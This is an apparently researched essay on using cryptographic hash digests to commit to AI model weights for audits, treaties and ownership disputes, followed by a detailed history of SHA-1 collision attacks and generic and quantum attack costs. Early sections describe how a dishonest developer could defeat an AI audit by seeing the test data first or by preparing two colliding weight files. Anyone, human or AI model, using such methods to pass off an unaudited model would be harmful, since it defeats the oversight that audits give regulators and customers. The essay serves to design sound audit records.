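*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an audit commitment in which an insurance company uses a secret model to decide claims. An auditor certifies the model, and customers want to know that the company has not switched to another one since. A binding commitment assures them of this, but it doesn't help if the company saw the test data before committing. Luck and colleagues produced models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then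 scored less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this. An auditor therefore has to receive the commitment first and then use test data that the developer has never seen.

The distrusted party in a training log is the trainer, who has a great deal of freedom. *Training Witnesses* is meant to show whether a particular text, such as the questions of a test on which the model later did well, was in the training data. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training program, the data and the storage. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) starts from a similar suspicion, that a developer who has broken the rules on data will want to hide what it used. If collisions were feasible, the trainer could prepare two batches of data with the same digest, train on the forbidden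 batch and later show the permitted one. Falsifying the weights in the log would probably be harder, because the trainer can choose the data freely, while the weights come from a calculation that a checker may repeat.

Xie and colleagues' system mainly guards against someone who obtains the finished weights and invents a training history to claim the model. This person doesn't need a collision if nobody recorded the real history first, so the system puts dated commitments to the training checkpoints on a blockchain.

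Proposals for AI treaties use digests because states will not hand over their models. Under the plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023), the inspecting side holds only digests of the training data and of snapshots of the weights. The files go to a computing cluster that both sides trust, which checks them against the digests and tests whether the training followed the agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally record a short hash of the weights in their memory and, ideally, sign it. The paper estimates that this is one to five years away. The chip's signature stops the state from inventing a digest, but the state still decides what the chip trains, so the record needs collision resistance.

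In court, a collision can also count against the person who made it. Hoffman and Schneier describe a contractor who prepares two contracts with the same digest, one for $10 and one for $10,000, gets the customer to sign the $10 contract and sues for the larger sum. The signature is valid for both. If the customer has kept the original, however, the court can see two contracts with the same digest, which does not happen by accident, and may suspect fraud. An auditor therefore needs to keep a copy of the tested weights, or make sure that someone independent does, because if the only file left in 2046 is the one the developer supplied, nobody will be able to tell that there were two.

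Disputes over who owns a model need a commitment from each side. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) describes a procedure for models with watermarks, hidden signals that developers build in so that they can recognize copies. Before releasing its model, each claimant would publish a time-stamped commitment to its secret key, its detection method and that model's digest, with a random value included. If a dispute arose, an independent auditor would open the commitments, record the suspect model's digest and run each detector with the settings fixed in advance. The commitments must be hiding, so that a rival can't learn the key from them, and binding, so that a claimant can't adjust its detector until it finds a watermark in the suspect model. The paper presents this as a way of handling evidence and leaves legal ownership to the court.

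### Files partly supplied by someone else

An honest developer may publish a digest of material that it did not entirely choose. Suppose a contractor supplies the part of a model that processes images, and the developer includes the contractor's weight file in the release unchanged. The contractor has prepared two versions of the file with the same digest, one of them harmless. The developer tests the harmless version, lists its digest in the manifest and signs the manifest. If the contractor can later swap in the other version on a download site, every check against the manifest will still succeed. An outsider would normally need a second preimage to make this swap, but the contractor needs only a collision because it prepared both versions.

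Whether this works depends on how much the contractor can predict. Hoffman and Schneier advise designers to ask who can predict the beginning of the material as well as who selects it. They suggest that certificate issuers add something unpredictable, such as a random part of the serial number. Similarly, a developer that trained the contractor's weights further before release would probably be safe, because the weights would change in ways the contractor could not predict.

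*Randomized Hashing for Digital Signatures* (Dang, 2009), a NIST recommendation, gives a general remedy for cases in which one party prepares a message and another signs it. After the preparer hands over the message, the signer picks a random value of 80 to 1,024 bits, combines it with the message and hashes the result. The signer keeps the value secret until the signature exists, and users later need it to check the signature. Two files prepared to share a plain digest will almost certainly have different digests once the random value is mixed in. The value must go in before or throughout the file, because SHA-256 reads from beginning to end and the two files could already have produced the same intermediate result before it reached a value added only at the end.

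This changes the contractor's task, because the file is now fixed before anyone knows which variant of the hash function will apply to it, as in Rogaway and Shrimpton's version of the second-preimage game with a random function. The method does not protect against a dishonest signer, though, and Dang warns that it may even reduce security when the signer prepares the whole message. In its *Announcement of Proposal to Withdraw Special Publication 800-106*, from October 2022, NIST explained that the recommendation had served its purpose of protecting signatures made with SHA-1, and that some newer signature schemes have randomness built in. Signers may still use the method.

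An auditor who receives the actual weights could use the same idea against the developer by picking a random value after the files arrive and putting both the value and the randomized digest in the report. The developer would have had to prepare its two models without knowing the value. If the developer hands over only a digest and keeps the model secret, the auditor has nothing to randomize and must rely on the hash function's collision resistance.

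## The birthday bound and the cost of generic attacks

How hard it is to find a collision depends first on the length of the digest. Anyone can attack any hash function, without knowing its design, by hashing files until two digests match. Cryptographers call this a generic attack, and the computation it requires limits the security of every hash function with digests of a given length.

### Why a collision takes less work than a second preimage

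Suppose an attacker hashes q different files with a function that produces m-bit digests. If the digests are effectively random, any two of them match with probability 2^-m. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of digests, or about q²/2, so the expected number of matching pairs is about q²/2^(m+1), which reaches one half when q = 2^(m/2).

To get the probability of at least one match, take the files in order. The second digest misses the first with probability 1 − 1/2^m, the third misses both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/2^m, and so on. For small x, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x), so multiplying all these factors together gives

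P(at least one collision) ≈ 1 − exp(−q²/2^(m+1)).

An attacker who hashes q = 2^(m/2) files has a 39% chance of finding a collision. The chance reaches 50% with 1.18 times as many files and 86% with twice as many. For smaller q, it is roughly proportional to the square of q, so an attacker who hashes a thousandth as many files succeeds with a probability of about one in two million.

The number 2^(m/2) is called the birthday bound, after a puzzle about shared birthdays. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs. With 365 days in place of 2^m, the same approximation gives a 50% chance that two people in the group share a birthday. The exact figure is 50.7%.

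In a second-preimage attack, one of the two digests is fixed in advance. Hashing q files gives the attacker only q chances of a match instead of q²/2, and the probability of success is about 1 − exp(−q/2^m). Success becomes likely only when q is near 2^m. A generic preimage attack takes about as many hashes.

| Digest length in bits | Example | Work for a collision | Work for a second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
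| 128 | MD5 | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 160 | SHA-1 | 2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 | 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48 |
| 256 | SHA-256 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 384 | SHA-384 | 2^192 ≈ 6.3 × 10^57 | 2^384 ≈ 3.9 × 10^115 |
| 512 | SHA-512 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 | 2^512 ≈ 1.3 × 10^154 |

The size of weight files hardly raises these costs, because files that differ only in their last blocks share almost all of the calculation.

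Real hash functions do not pick digests at random, and some digests may belong to more files than others, which can only help the attacker. Bernstein (2009), in *Cost analysis of hash collisions*, proves that for any function from strings of m + c bits to digests of m bits, two random strings collide with probability at least 2^-m − 2^-(m+c). The number of colliding pairs depends on the sum of the squares of the number of strings that share each digest, and that sum is smallest when every digest has the same number of strings. For a weight file, c is in the billions, so the second term is negligible, and no design can make a random pair of such files less likely to match than about one in 2^m.

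Shortening a digest reduces the work that both attacks require. The cr.yp.to blog's *Quantum algorithms to find collisions* (2017), also by Bernstein, gives the example of cutting SHA-256 to 40 bits and trying 2^21 inputs, or about two million. The formula above gives an 86% chance of a collision. A report that printed only the first 10 of a SHA-256 digest's 64 characters would also show only 40 bits, and a dishonest developer could find a collision with a laptop.

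### Accidental matches

The same formula gives the chance that files share a digest by accident. A trillion different files, more than a hundred for every person on Earth, form about 5 × 10^23 pairs, or 2^79. The chance that at least one pair shares a SHA-1 digest is therefore about 2^79/2^160 = 2^-81, or 3 in 10^25. For SHA-256 it is about 2^-177, or 4 in 10^54. Even for MD5 it is only about one in 700 trillion.

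The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 have not changed these odds, because they require specially constructed files. A court that finds two different files with the same full SHA-1 digest can therefore still suspect fraud, as with the two contracts.

Abbreviated digests are much more likely to collide than full ones. Among a million files, the chance that at least two share the first 10 characters of their digests is more than one in three. Such labels are convenient in conversation, but a large archive that relied on them could mix up files even without an attacker.

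### The Bitcoin network as a yardstick

Numbers such as 2^80 and 2^128 are easier to judge as times, and the Bitcoin network offers a convenient rate. Bitcoin miners compete to find a short block of data, called a header, whose digest falls below a target. Each attempt applies SHA-256 twice to an 80-byte header. The network adjusts the difficulty of this search so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, and the difficulty therefore shows how fast the miners are hashing. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, gives the usual formula:

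hashes per second ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / 600.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose by 7.61% to 145.09 trillion on November 27, 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). This corresponds to 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second. The rate moves up and down. The previous adjustment, two weeks earlier, lowered the difficulty by 9.13%.

| Work | What it buys | Time at the network's rate |
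|---|---|---|
| 2^64 | A collision for a 128-bit digest | 18 milliseconds |
| 2^80 | A collision for a 160-bit digest | 19 minutes |
| 2^128 | A collision for a 256-bit digest | 10.4 billion years |
| 2^160 | A second preimage for a 160-bit digest | 4.5 × 10^19 years |
| 2^192 | A collision for a 384-bit digest | 1.9 × 10^29 years |
| 2^256 | A second preimage for a 256-bit digest | 3.5 × 10^48 years |

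Since each Bitcoin hash contains at least two SHA-256 computations, a network built to compute single hashes might need half as long or less, but this doesn't change any conclusion here. The existing machines only mine, so they don't threaten anyone's records. They do show how much hashing people have been willing to pay for. Dallaire-Demers estimates that they drew 10 to 15 gigawatts of power in January 2025.

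An energy estimate leads to the same conclusion without assuming any particular speed. Dallaire-Demers lists a recent mining machine that uses about 17.5 joules per trillion hashes. At that efficiency, 2^80 hashes take about 5.9 million kilowatt-hours, which a large company could buy. The 2^128 hashes for a SHA-256 collision would take tens of millions of times the electricity the world uses in a year.

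A 160-bit digest is therefore too short for records that need collision resistance, even if the hash function has no flaws. NIST cited the potential for brute-force attack, along with the published attacks on SHA-1's design, as a reason for disallowing SHA-1 in digital signatures at the end of 2013. A 256-bit digest has a very large margin. If the network's rate doubled every year until 2046, it would be about a million times higher than today, and 2^128 hashes would still take about 10,000 years.

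### How very long files lower second-preimage strength

For some hash functions, finding a second preimage of a very long file takes less than 2^m work, and weight files are among the longest files anyone hashes. The running value that SHA-1 and SHA-256 carry from block to block is only as long as the digest. A file of 2^k blocks produces about 2^k running values, each an extra target for the attacker. Both functions add the file's length to the last block, partly to make these extra targets useless.

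Kelsey and Schneier (2005), in *Second Preimages on n-Bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work*, showed that this protection fails for every hash function built in this way. Richard Drews Dean had already shown in 1999 that it fails for some of them, including SHA-1. For a file of 2^k blocks, the work for a second preimage falls from 2^m to about

k × 2^(m/2+1) + 2^(m−k+1).

For any realistic file the second term is far larger than the first, so each doubling of the file's length reduces the hash function's strength by one bit. NIST uses this result in its table of security strengths, which lists SHA-1's second-preimage strength as 160 − L(M) bits and SHA-256's as 256 − L(M), where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A one-terabyte file has 8 × 10^12 bits, or 15.6 billion blocks, so L(M) is 33.9. That leaves about 126 bits for SHA-1 and 222 for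 SHA-256.

| File | Blocks | SHA-1 strength in bits | SHA-256 strength in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 2^14 | 146 | 242 |
| 17 gigabytes (one Kimi K3 weight file) | 2^28 | 132 | 228 |
| 1 terabyte | 2^34 | 126 | 222 |
| 2^60 bytes (about a million terabytes) | 2^54 | 106 | 202 |

NIST's table shows no loss of second-preimage strength on long messages for SHA-384 and the SHA-3 functions. These functions carry a running value longer than the digest, which is one of the remedies Kelsey and Schneier suggested.

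The loss has no practical effect on model records today. For a terabyte file, SHA-1's remaining 126 bits of security would take nearly three billion years to break at the Bitcoin network's rate. Kelsey and Schneier called their attack theoretical because it always takes at least as much computation as finding a collision. An attacker with enough computing power to carry it out could already break any record that depends on collision resistance.

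An older result by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle applies to every hash function. Given 2^k digests of m bits each, an attacker can expect to match one of them after about 2^(m−k) attempts, but cannot choose which. If a public log held a trillion SHA-1 digests and a forger were content to imitate any one of the files, the work would fall from 2^160 to 2^120 attempts, which would still take 45 million years at the network's rate. Hashing a model in chunks creates the same problem, since the forger may be content to replace any chunk. With the 1.56 million chunks of Kimi K3 in the earlier example, SHA-1 would have about 139 bits of strength left and SHA-256 about 235.

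Kelsey and Schneier found it hard to justify relying on hash functions of this type for more than m/2 bits of security, because the functions start to lose other expected properties once an attacker can do 2^(m/2) work. Someone planning a record for 2046 can follow this advice without extra work by counting on 128 bits from SHA-256 for every purpose, including those that need only second-preimage resistance.

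### Quantum search for preimages

All these figures assume ordinary computers. A quantum computer, which stores information in qubits that can hold combinations of 0 and 1, needs far fewer steps for some problems. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm finds a particular item among N after about √N evaluations, while an ordinary search needs about N. Applied to hash functions, it would find a preimage or second preimage after about 2^(m/2) evaluations, which is 2^128 for SHA-256 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

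The 19 minutes in the table above does not apply to the 2^80 steps of Grover's search, which have to run one after another. The Bitcoin network reaches its speed by running huge numbers of machines in parallel, but splitting Grover's search among M quantum computers makes it only √M times faster. The cr.yp.to blog assumes a quantum computer that takes one microsecond per evaluation and an attacker willing to wait ten years. The machine would complete about 2^48 steps in that time, enough to search 2^96 possibilities, so attacking a 160-bit digest would take 2^64 such machines.

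Real machines would probably be much slower, because qubits make errors and correcting them takes most of the hardware. Dallaire-Demers estimates that a quantum computer with 17 million physical qubits would need about 5 × 10^15 years to find a preimage for a Bitcoin address. The address is a 160-bit digest like SHA-1's, but it comes from other hash functions. By the square-root rule, finishing in 20 years would take more than 10^28 of these computers.

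Dallaire-Demers estimates that finding a SHA-256 preimage within ten minutes would take more than 10^75 qubits. The ten-minute limit comes from Bitcoin, and a forger with more time would need far fewer. An earlier estimate he cites, which has no time limit, is about 2^166 units of work, where a unit is one error-corrected qubit running for one cycle. This is about 2^38 times Grover's 2^128 because it includes error correction and the work of computing SHA-256 on qubits.

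### Quantum search for collisions

Collisions are the more serious concern for audit commitments, since finding one on an ordinary computer already takes far less computation than finding a preimage. In *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem*, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp (1997) combined Grover's search with a large table of digests to find collisions in only about 2^(m/3) evaluations of the hash function, or 2^85 for SHA-256 instead of 2^128. According to the review *Quantum Algorithms* (2008), no quantum algorithm that treats the function as a black box can find a collision with substantially fewer evaluations.

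But the table also needs about 2^(m/3) entries, and the quantum computer has to read it during the search. For SHA-256, the digests alone would take as much space as a quadrillion copies of Kimi K3. A smaller table means a longer search. If S is the number of entries and T the number of evaluations, S × T² must be at least 2^m. With a trillion entries, the search would take 2^108 evaluations. Brassard and colleagues acknowledged that quantum memory was scarce, but thought that a memory used only for reading might be easier to build.

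Bernstein argues that the memory removes the advantage entirely, because a signal on a flat chip needs time proportional to √M to cross a table of M entries. Sorting the table also doesn't help in a quantum search as it would on an ordinary computer, because the quantum computer examines many candidates in combination and each comparison involves the entire table.

Even at the speed that Brassard and colleagues claimed, the algorithm compares badly with ordinary hardware. Bernstein's standard of comparison is a design that Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener published in 1994, in which M ordinary processors share the search and finish M times sooner than one. For a 256-bit digest, his formulas give these approximate figures:

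| Machine | Size (processors or table entries) | Time (hash computations in sequence) | Size × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, at the claimed speed | 2^85 | 2^85 | 2^171 |
| Ordinary | 2^43 | 2^85 | 2^128 |
| Ordinary | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| Ordinary | 2^85 | 2^43 | 2^128 |

An ordinary machine can match the quantum computer's time with a tiny fraction of its hardware. Grover and Terry Rudolph had already noted in *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?* (2003) that anyone with that much quantum hardware could get the same speedup by running plain quantum searches in parallel.

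In 2017 André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher presented a collision algorithm that uses less quantum memory. They claimed that a parallel version beat ordinary computers on size multiplied by time, with a product of about 2^(12m/25) for an m-bit hash. Bernstein replied on the cr.yp.to blog that they had left out the ordinary memory in their design, and that the correct figure was 2^(13m/25). For SHA-256 this correction removes the claimed advantage, because it raises the product from about 2^123 to about 2^133, compared with 2^128 for ordinary computers.

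Bernstein also insisted that his conclusion covered only known algorithms and complained that the three had presented it as a claim about all possible ones. This limit matters for a record meant to last 20 years. If someone found a cheap way around the memory problem, the only general protection left would be the proven minimum of about 2^85 evaluations. The Bitcoin network computes that many ordinary hashes in 13 hours. A developer who wants to be safe even then could publish a 384-bit digest, for which the minimum is 2^128 evaluations.

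NIST does not expect to replace its hash standards because of quantum computers, although it will drop versions with only 112 bits of security. Its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) calls hash functions and related tools "significantly less vulnerable" to known quantum attacks than today's public-key standards, which include the usual digital signatures. The draft sorts algorithms into security categories from 1 to 5. An algorithm in category 1 should be at least as hard to break as a 128-bit encryption key is to find. SHA-256 is in category 2 against collisions and category 5 against preimages. SHA-1 is in category 1 against preimages but below category 1 against collisions.

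### A ceiling on collision strength

The birthday bound is the maximum collision resistance of an m-bit hash function. Designers can raise it only by making the digest longer, but a design flaw can let attackers find collisions with less work. Cryptographers regard a function as broken once someone describes an attack that needs fewer than 2^(m/2) computations, even if nobody can yet carry it out. In NIST's table, SHA-256 has a collision strength of 128 bits, exactly half its digest length. The entry for SHA-1 is "<80" because researchers have found ways to exploit its design. The figure of ten billion years for SHA-256 assumes that nobody finds a comparable shortcut, and the digest length doesn't show whether one exists.

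## The attacks on SHA-1 from 2005 to 2020

The US National Security Agency designed SHA-1, and NIST made it a standard in 1995 to replace a 1993 version now called SHA-0. For ten years nobody published a way to find SHA-1 collisions with less than the generic 2^80 work. The table shows what followed. An attack's work is the number of plain SHA-1 hashes the same machines could have computed in the time the attack takes.

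| Year | Result | Work | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision attack on full SHA-1 | 2^69 | No |
| 2006 | Collision for 64 of the 80 steps | 2^35 | Yes |
| 2007 | Collision for 70 steps | 2^44 | Yes |
| 2010 | Collision for 73 steps | 2^50.7 | Yes |
| 2011 | Collision for 75 steps | 2^57.7 | Yes |
| 2013 | Better collision attack on full SHA-1 | 2^61 | No |
| 2015 | Collision inside the function, with free starting values | 2^57.5 | Yes |
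| 2017 | Collision for full SHA-1 | 2^63.1 | Yes |
| 2020 | Improved collision attack on full SHA-1 | 2^61.2 | No |
| 2020 | Collision between files with freely chosen beginnings | 2^63.4 | Yes |

### The attack of 2005

Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published the first entry in the table. Their attack needs 2^69 SHA-1 computations, about 2,000 times fewer than the generic attack, so SHA-1 was broken from then on by the cryptographers' definition. The attack still required far too much computation to run in practice. One core of a server processor from the mid-2010s would need nearly two million years to complete it.

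All the collision results in the table come from differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a difference of a few chosen bits between two inputs spreads as the hash function processes both. In an ideal hash function the difference would spread unpredictably, but in SHA-1 certain patterns of differences are unusually likely to develop predictably and then cancel out, which gives the two inputs the same digest. An attacker has to try many pairs of inputs before one follows the pattern, so the computation an attack needs depends mostly on how likely the pattern is. Much of the progress after 2005 came from calculating these probabilities more exactly and from spending less computation on pairs that were going to fail.

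A small change in a design can make such patterns much less likely. NIST's 1995 standard changed SHA-0 into SHA-1 only by adding one rotation of bits to the step that expands each block of the file. The best published collision attack on SHA-0 needs about 2^33.6 computations, which a decent smartphone can do. The comparable figure for SHA-1 in 2017 was more than a hundred million times higher.

### Shortened versions and a collision inside the function

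SHA-1 mixes each block of a file into its running value in 80 steps. When attacking all 80 would take too much computation, researchers often attack a version with fewer steps to show that their method works. Between 2006 and 2011, they extended these attacks from 64 steps to 75.

These results were a poor guide to when the full function would be broken. From 64 to 70 steps, each additional step multiplied the work by about 3, and from 73 to 75 steps by about 11. Extending that last rate to 80 steps would have given an estimate of about 2^75, more than the 2005 attack already needed. In 2013 Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, estimated 2^61 for the full function. He had found a way to compute exactly the best probability of a pattern over a range of steps, which earlier researchers had only approximated.

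Two years later, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, presented a collision for all 80 steps. In a freestart collision, the attacker can choose the starting value, which is normally fixed, as well as the block, and here the two starting values were different. The result therefore couldn't be used to make two files with the same SHA-1 digest, and no general method is known for turning a freestart collision into a real one. But designers had justified SHA-1's construction with a proof that the whole function resists collisions if the part that processes a single block does, and after 2015 that proof no longer applied to SHA-1.

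The computation took about ten days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), and renting the equivalent from Amazon would have cost about $2,000. The three researchers combined the GPU speed they measured in this attack with Stevens's method of 2013, and predicted that a real collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing time. Attackers with 512 GPUs of their own would need between 49 and 78 days.

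Jovanovic (2015), in the mailing list post *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY*, used MD5 as a guide to how soon a real SHA-1 collision might follow the freestart collision. MD5's first freestart collisions appeared in 1996 and its first real collision in 2004. He added that the comparison made SHA-1 look safer than it was, because nobody in 1996 knew how to construct real collisions for MD5, whereas a method for SHA-1 already existed and needed an estimated 2^60.3 to 2^65.3 operations. The real SHA-1 collision came 16 months later and took a number of operations within that range.

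### The collision of 2017

In February 2017 a team from CWI and Google published two PDF files that show different pictures but have the same SHA-1 digest. They called the attack SHAttered. *The first collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, estimates the work at 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, or about 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 100 years on a single GPU. The attack was more than 100,000 times faster than a generic search.

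The two files begin with the same bytes, which include the words "SHA-1 is dead!!!!!", and end with the same bytes. They differ only in two consecutive blocks, or 128 bytes. Those bytes affect how a PDF viewer reads the image data that follows, so the viewer displays a different picture for each file. Since the running values are equal again after the second block, the digests still match if someone adds the same data to the end of both files. Finding one collision takes a lot of computation, but it can then be used to make any number of matching pairs that share the same opening and the same two pairs of blocks.

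The first of the two blocks took most of the processor time, and nearly half of that went into a second solution that was largely redundant. The second block was harder, and the team used GPUs to find it. Renting Amazon machines for the GPU part alone would have cost about $560,000 at the list price, or about $110,000 for an attacker who waited for cheaper spare capacity. The team was lucky with the second block, which would on average have taken about two and a half times as many attempts. Depending on luck and equipment, the same method could have taken from about 2^62 to 2^65 computations.

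A collision of this kind is awkward to exploit with model weights. In a 16-bit format, 128 bytes hold 64 weights, so the two files would differ in only 64 of their billions of weights. The picture trick worked because of how viewers read images inside PDF files. A collision between files that differ from the start would be much more useful to someone trying to pass off one model as another.

### Freely chosen beginnings

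In January 2020 Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, announced the first such collision for SHA-1. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker first picks two different beginnings, P and P′, and then finds two endings, M and M′, such that

H(P | M) = H(P′ | M′).

The generic attack needs 2^80 computations for a chosen-prefix collision, as it does for a plain collision, but shortcuts are harder to find. After two unrelated beginnings, the hash function's two running values differ in ways the attacker can't control, and the endings have to remove all these differences. The best attack published in 2013 needed 2^77.1 computations, little better than the generic attack. Leurent and Peyrin lowered this to 2^67.1 in 2019, and then to 2^63.4 in the attack they carried out.

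The computation ran for two months on 900 gaming GPUs, which the two researchers rented for $75,000. They estimated that a repeat would cost about $45,000, because GPU prices had been high and they had lost some weeks of computing to preparation. Their improvements reduced the price of a plain collision to about $11,000.

On the GPU that Leurent and Peyrin used as their standard, their plain attack is about eleven times better than the one Stevens described in 2013, although the table shows nearly equal exponents for the two. Stevens's estimate of 2^61 was for ordinary processors. His attack is cheaper to run on a GPU, but GPUs speed up plain hashing even more, so the same attack counts as more hash computations there. On Leurent and Peyrin's GPU it needs 2^64.7, compared with 2^61.2 for theirs. Comparing published attacks by the exponent alone can therefore mislead, and prices in dollars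 are often more informative.

Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated the attack on PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which people vouch for each other's keys. They made two keys, one with a victim's name and the other with an attacker's name and picture. PGP hashes each key together with its owner's details, and these two gave the same SHA-1 digest. If someone checks the attacker's identity and signs the attacker's key, the attacker can copy that signature to the key with the victim's name, where it is also valid. The attacker can then sign documents as the victim. The attacker chooses the names after computing the collision, so a single $45,000 collision works for any number of victims. Leurent and Peyrin dated the published keys far in the future to prevent misuse.

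Being able to choose the beginnings matters because the important part of a document usually has a fixed form, and an attacker needs two versions of it that both make sense. In a plain collision, the two files differ only in some random-looking bytes, so the attacker has to find a file format in which those bytes change the meaning. A chosen-prefix collision lets the attacker start with two meaningful versions and put the random-looking bytes where software ignores them. In 2008, researchers used a chosen-prefix collision in MD5 to forge a certificate authority, one of the bodies that browsers trust to confirm the identity of websites. They could in principle have used it to impersonate any secure site.

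This attack is the more dangerous one for the auditor because the beginnings could be two different models, one for the audit and one for the customers. Leurent and Peyrin's endings differ in fewer than 640 bytes, which nobody would notice by looking through 17 gigabytes of numbers. They demonstrated the attack only on keys, but any SHA-1 audit commitment made after 2020 can be trusted only if the developer did not spend the $45,000 to carry it out on models.

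Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures now offered "virtually no security in practice". Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, thought this went too far, since it was true only for an attacker with two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. The objection is sound for internet connections, where the attacker must finish in seconds, or at most minutes, while two computers agree on a key. It should not reassure an auditor much, because a developer has months to prepare its files before handing them over, and the price is small for a company that trains large models.

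An auditor who records both an MD5 and a SHA-1 digest of a file gets far less protection than a single SHA-256 digest would give. The two digests total 288 bits, so a generic search for a collision in both would take about 2^144 work, but Leurent and Peyrin estimate that an attacker could find one with about 2^67 computations, for about $720,000. That is 16 times as expensive as attacking SHA-1 alone.

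### Schneier's forecast and the actual cost

The best-known forecast dates from October 2012, when Jesse Walker of Intel estimated the price of a collision on a mailing list. Schneier reprinted the calculation for a wider audience in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, and people have usually quoted the figures as his.

Walker started from an early version of Stevens's attack, which needed 2^60 SHA-1 computations, and assumed that each took 2^14 processor cycles, for a total of 2^74 cycles. A server with 32 cores provided about 2^61 cycles a year. The attack would therefore take 2^13, or 8,192, server-years and cost $2.77 million at Amazon's prices. Walker then assumed that servers would double in speed every 18 months while the rent stayed the same. The table compares his forecast with the costs that researchers later published. I calculated the forecasts for 2017 and 2020 using his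 18-month rule.

| Year | Walker's forecast | Published cost of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | None |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (predicted from the freestart collision) |
| 2017 | About $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 (GPU part only) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | None |
| 2020 | About $69,000 | $11,000, or $45,000 with freely chosen beginnings |
| 2021 | $43,000 | None |

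After the 2017 collision, *SHA-1 Collision Found* (Schneier, 2017) called Walker's estimate "pretty accurate". It was accurate for that year, but by 2020 it was about six times too high. Walker had expected a collision to be within reach of organized crime by 2018 and of a university research project by 2021. Leurent and Peyrin, both academics, had produced the harder chosen-prefix kind of collision by January 2020.

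The forecast was accurate partly by luck, because its errors partly offset each other. Readers pointed out within hours that good software needed only about 2^8 cycles per SHA-1 computation, so Walker had overstated the number of cycles by a factor of about 64. Another reader objected that the servers Amazon rented at the price he used were roughly ten times weaker than the ones he described. The attack also took more than 2^60 computations.

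Walker's calculation left out GPUs, as he acknowledged, and he warned that they made switching to another hash function more urgent. One reader thought a more realistic attack would involve "a few grad students and a lot of GPUs", which is close to what happened. A forecast based on steady improvements in hardware also could not account for better attacks, which alone cut the computation needed for a plain collision by a factor of about eleven between 2017 and 2020.

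### How much warning there was

The 2005 attack gave 12 years of warning before the collision of February 2017, Walker's forecast gave a little over four, and the freestart collision gave 16 months. Schneier wrote that everyone had expected a collision "for over a decade". CWI's *Security guru Schneier* (2012) publicized Walker's forecast within a week.

Twelve years of warning is enough for a company whose customers replace its software every few years, but not for a record that must last 20 years. An auditor who put a SHA-1 digest in a 20-year report in 2004 had no published attack to worry about, but the first collision appeared in 2017, when the report still had to last another seven years. The auditor could have responded to the warning by protecting the old report in some other way, but only if someone was still responsible for it.

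The more dangerous chosen-prefix attack became practical with less warning. As late as 2018, the best published version needed 2^77.1 computations, and a cautious reader could have concluded that SHA-1 resisted such attacks nearly as well as when it became a standard. Within two years, that figure had fallen by a factor of about 13,000 and Leurent and Peyrin had a working example. Anyone who relies on published estimates of the computation needed for the specific attack they fear may get only a few months' notice. The first theoretical collision attack was a much earlier warning, even though it concerned a weaker kind of collision and needed too much computation for anyone to run.

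Published research also leaves out attacks that people keep secret. In May 2012, researchers found Flame, spyware that infected Windows computers in the Middle East by posing as an official update. Its forged signature depended on a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that its makers had developed and kept secret. Some discoveries remain secret today, although The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) mentions no affected hash functions.

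### No second preimage

In every attack described so far, the attacker made both files. Nobody has published a second preimage for full SHA-1. An outsider still has no practical way to replace an honest developer's weights with a different file that has the same SHA-1 digest, even if that digest dates from 2004 and is the only record of the weights.

Differential attacks do not help the outsider much, because they depend on the freedom to choose both inputs. As Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin explain, the attacker sets the bits of a block so that the pair is certain to follow the least likely part of the pattern. An honest developer's file is already fixed, and its blocks will almost certainly not have the bit values this requires.

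Researchers have therefore attacked preimages by other means, most successfully by splitting the computation into two parts, working on them separately from both ends and looking for a match in the middle. A method that finds preimages also finds second preimages of long files, as an earlier section showed, so the results apply to both kinds of resistance. *New Preimage Attacks against Reduced SHA-1* (Knellwolf and Khovratovich, 2012) lists two earlier attacks, on 44 steps with 2^157 computations and on 48 steps with 2^159.3. According to Knellwolf's *On the Preimage Resistance of SHA-1*, he and Khovratovich reduced the work for 48 steps to 2^152.1 and reached 57 steps with 2^158.8.

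*Higher-Order Differential Meet-in-The-Middle Preimage Attacks on SHA-1 and BLAKE* (Espitau, Fouque and Karpman, 2015) describes the best published preimage attack on SHA-1. It reaches 62 of the 80 steps with 2^159.3 computations. A generic search needs 2^160, about 1.6 times as many. By comparison, the first collision attack covered all 80 steps and was 2,000 times faster than a generic collision search.

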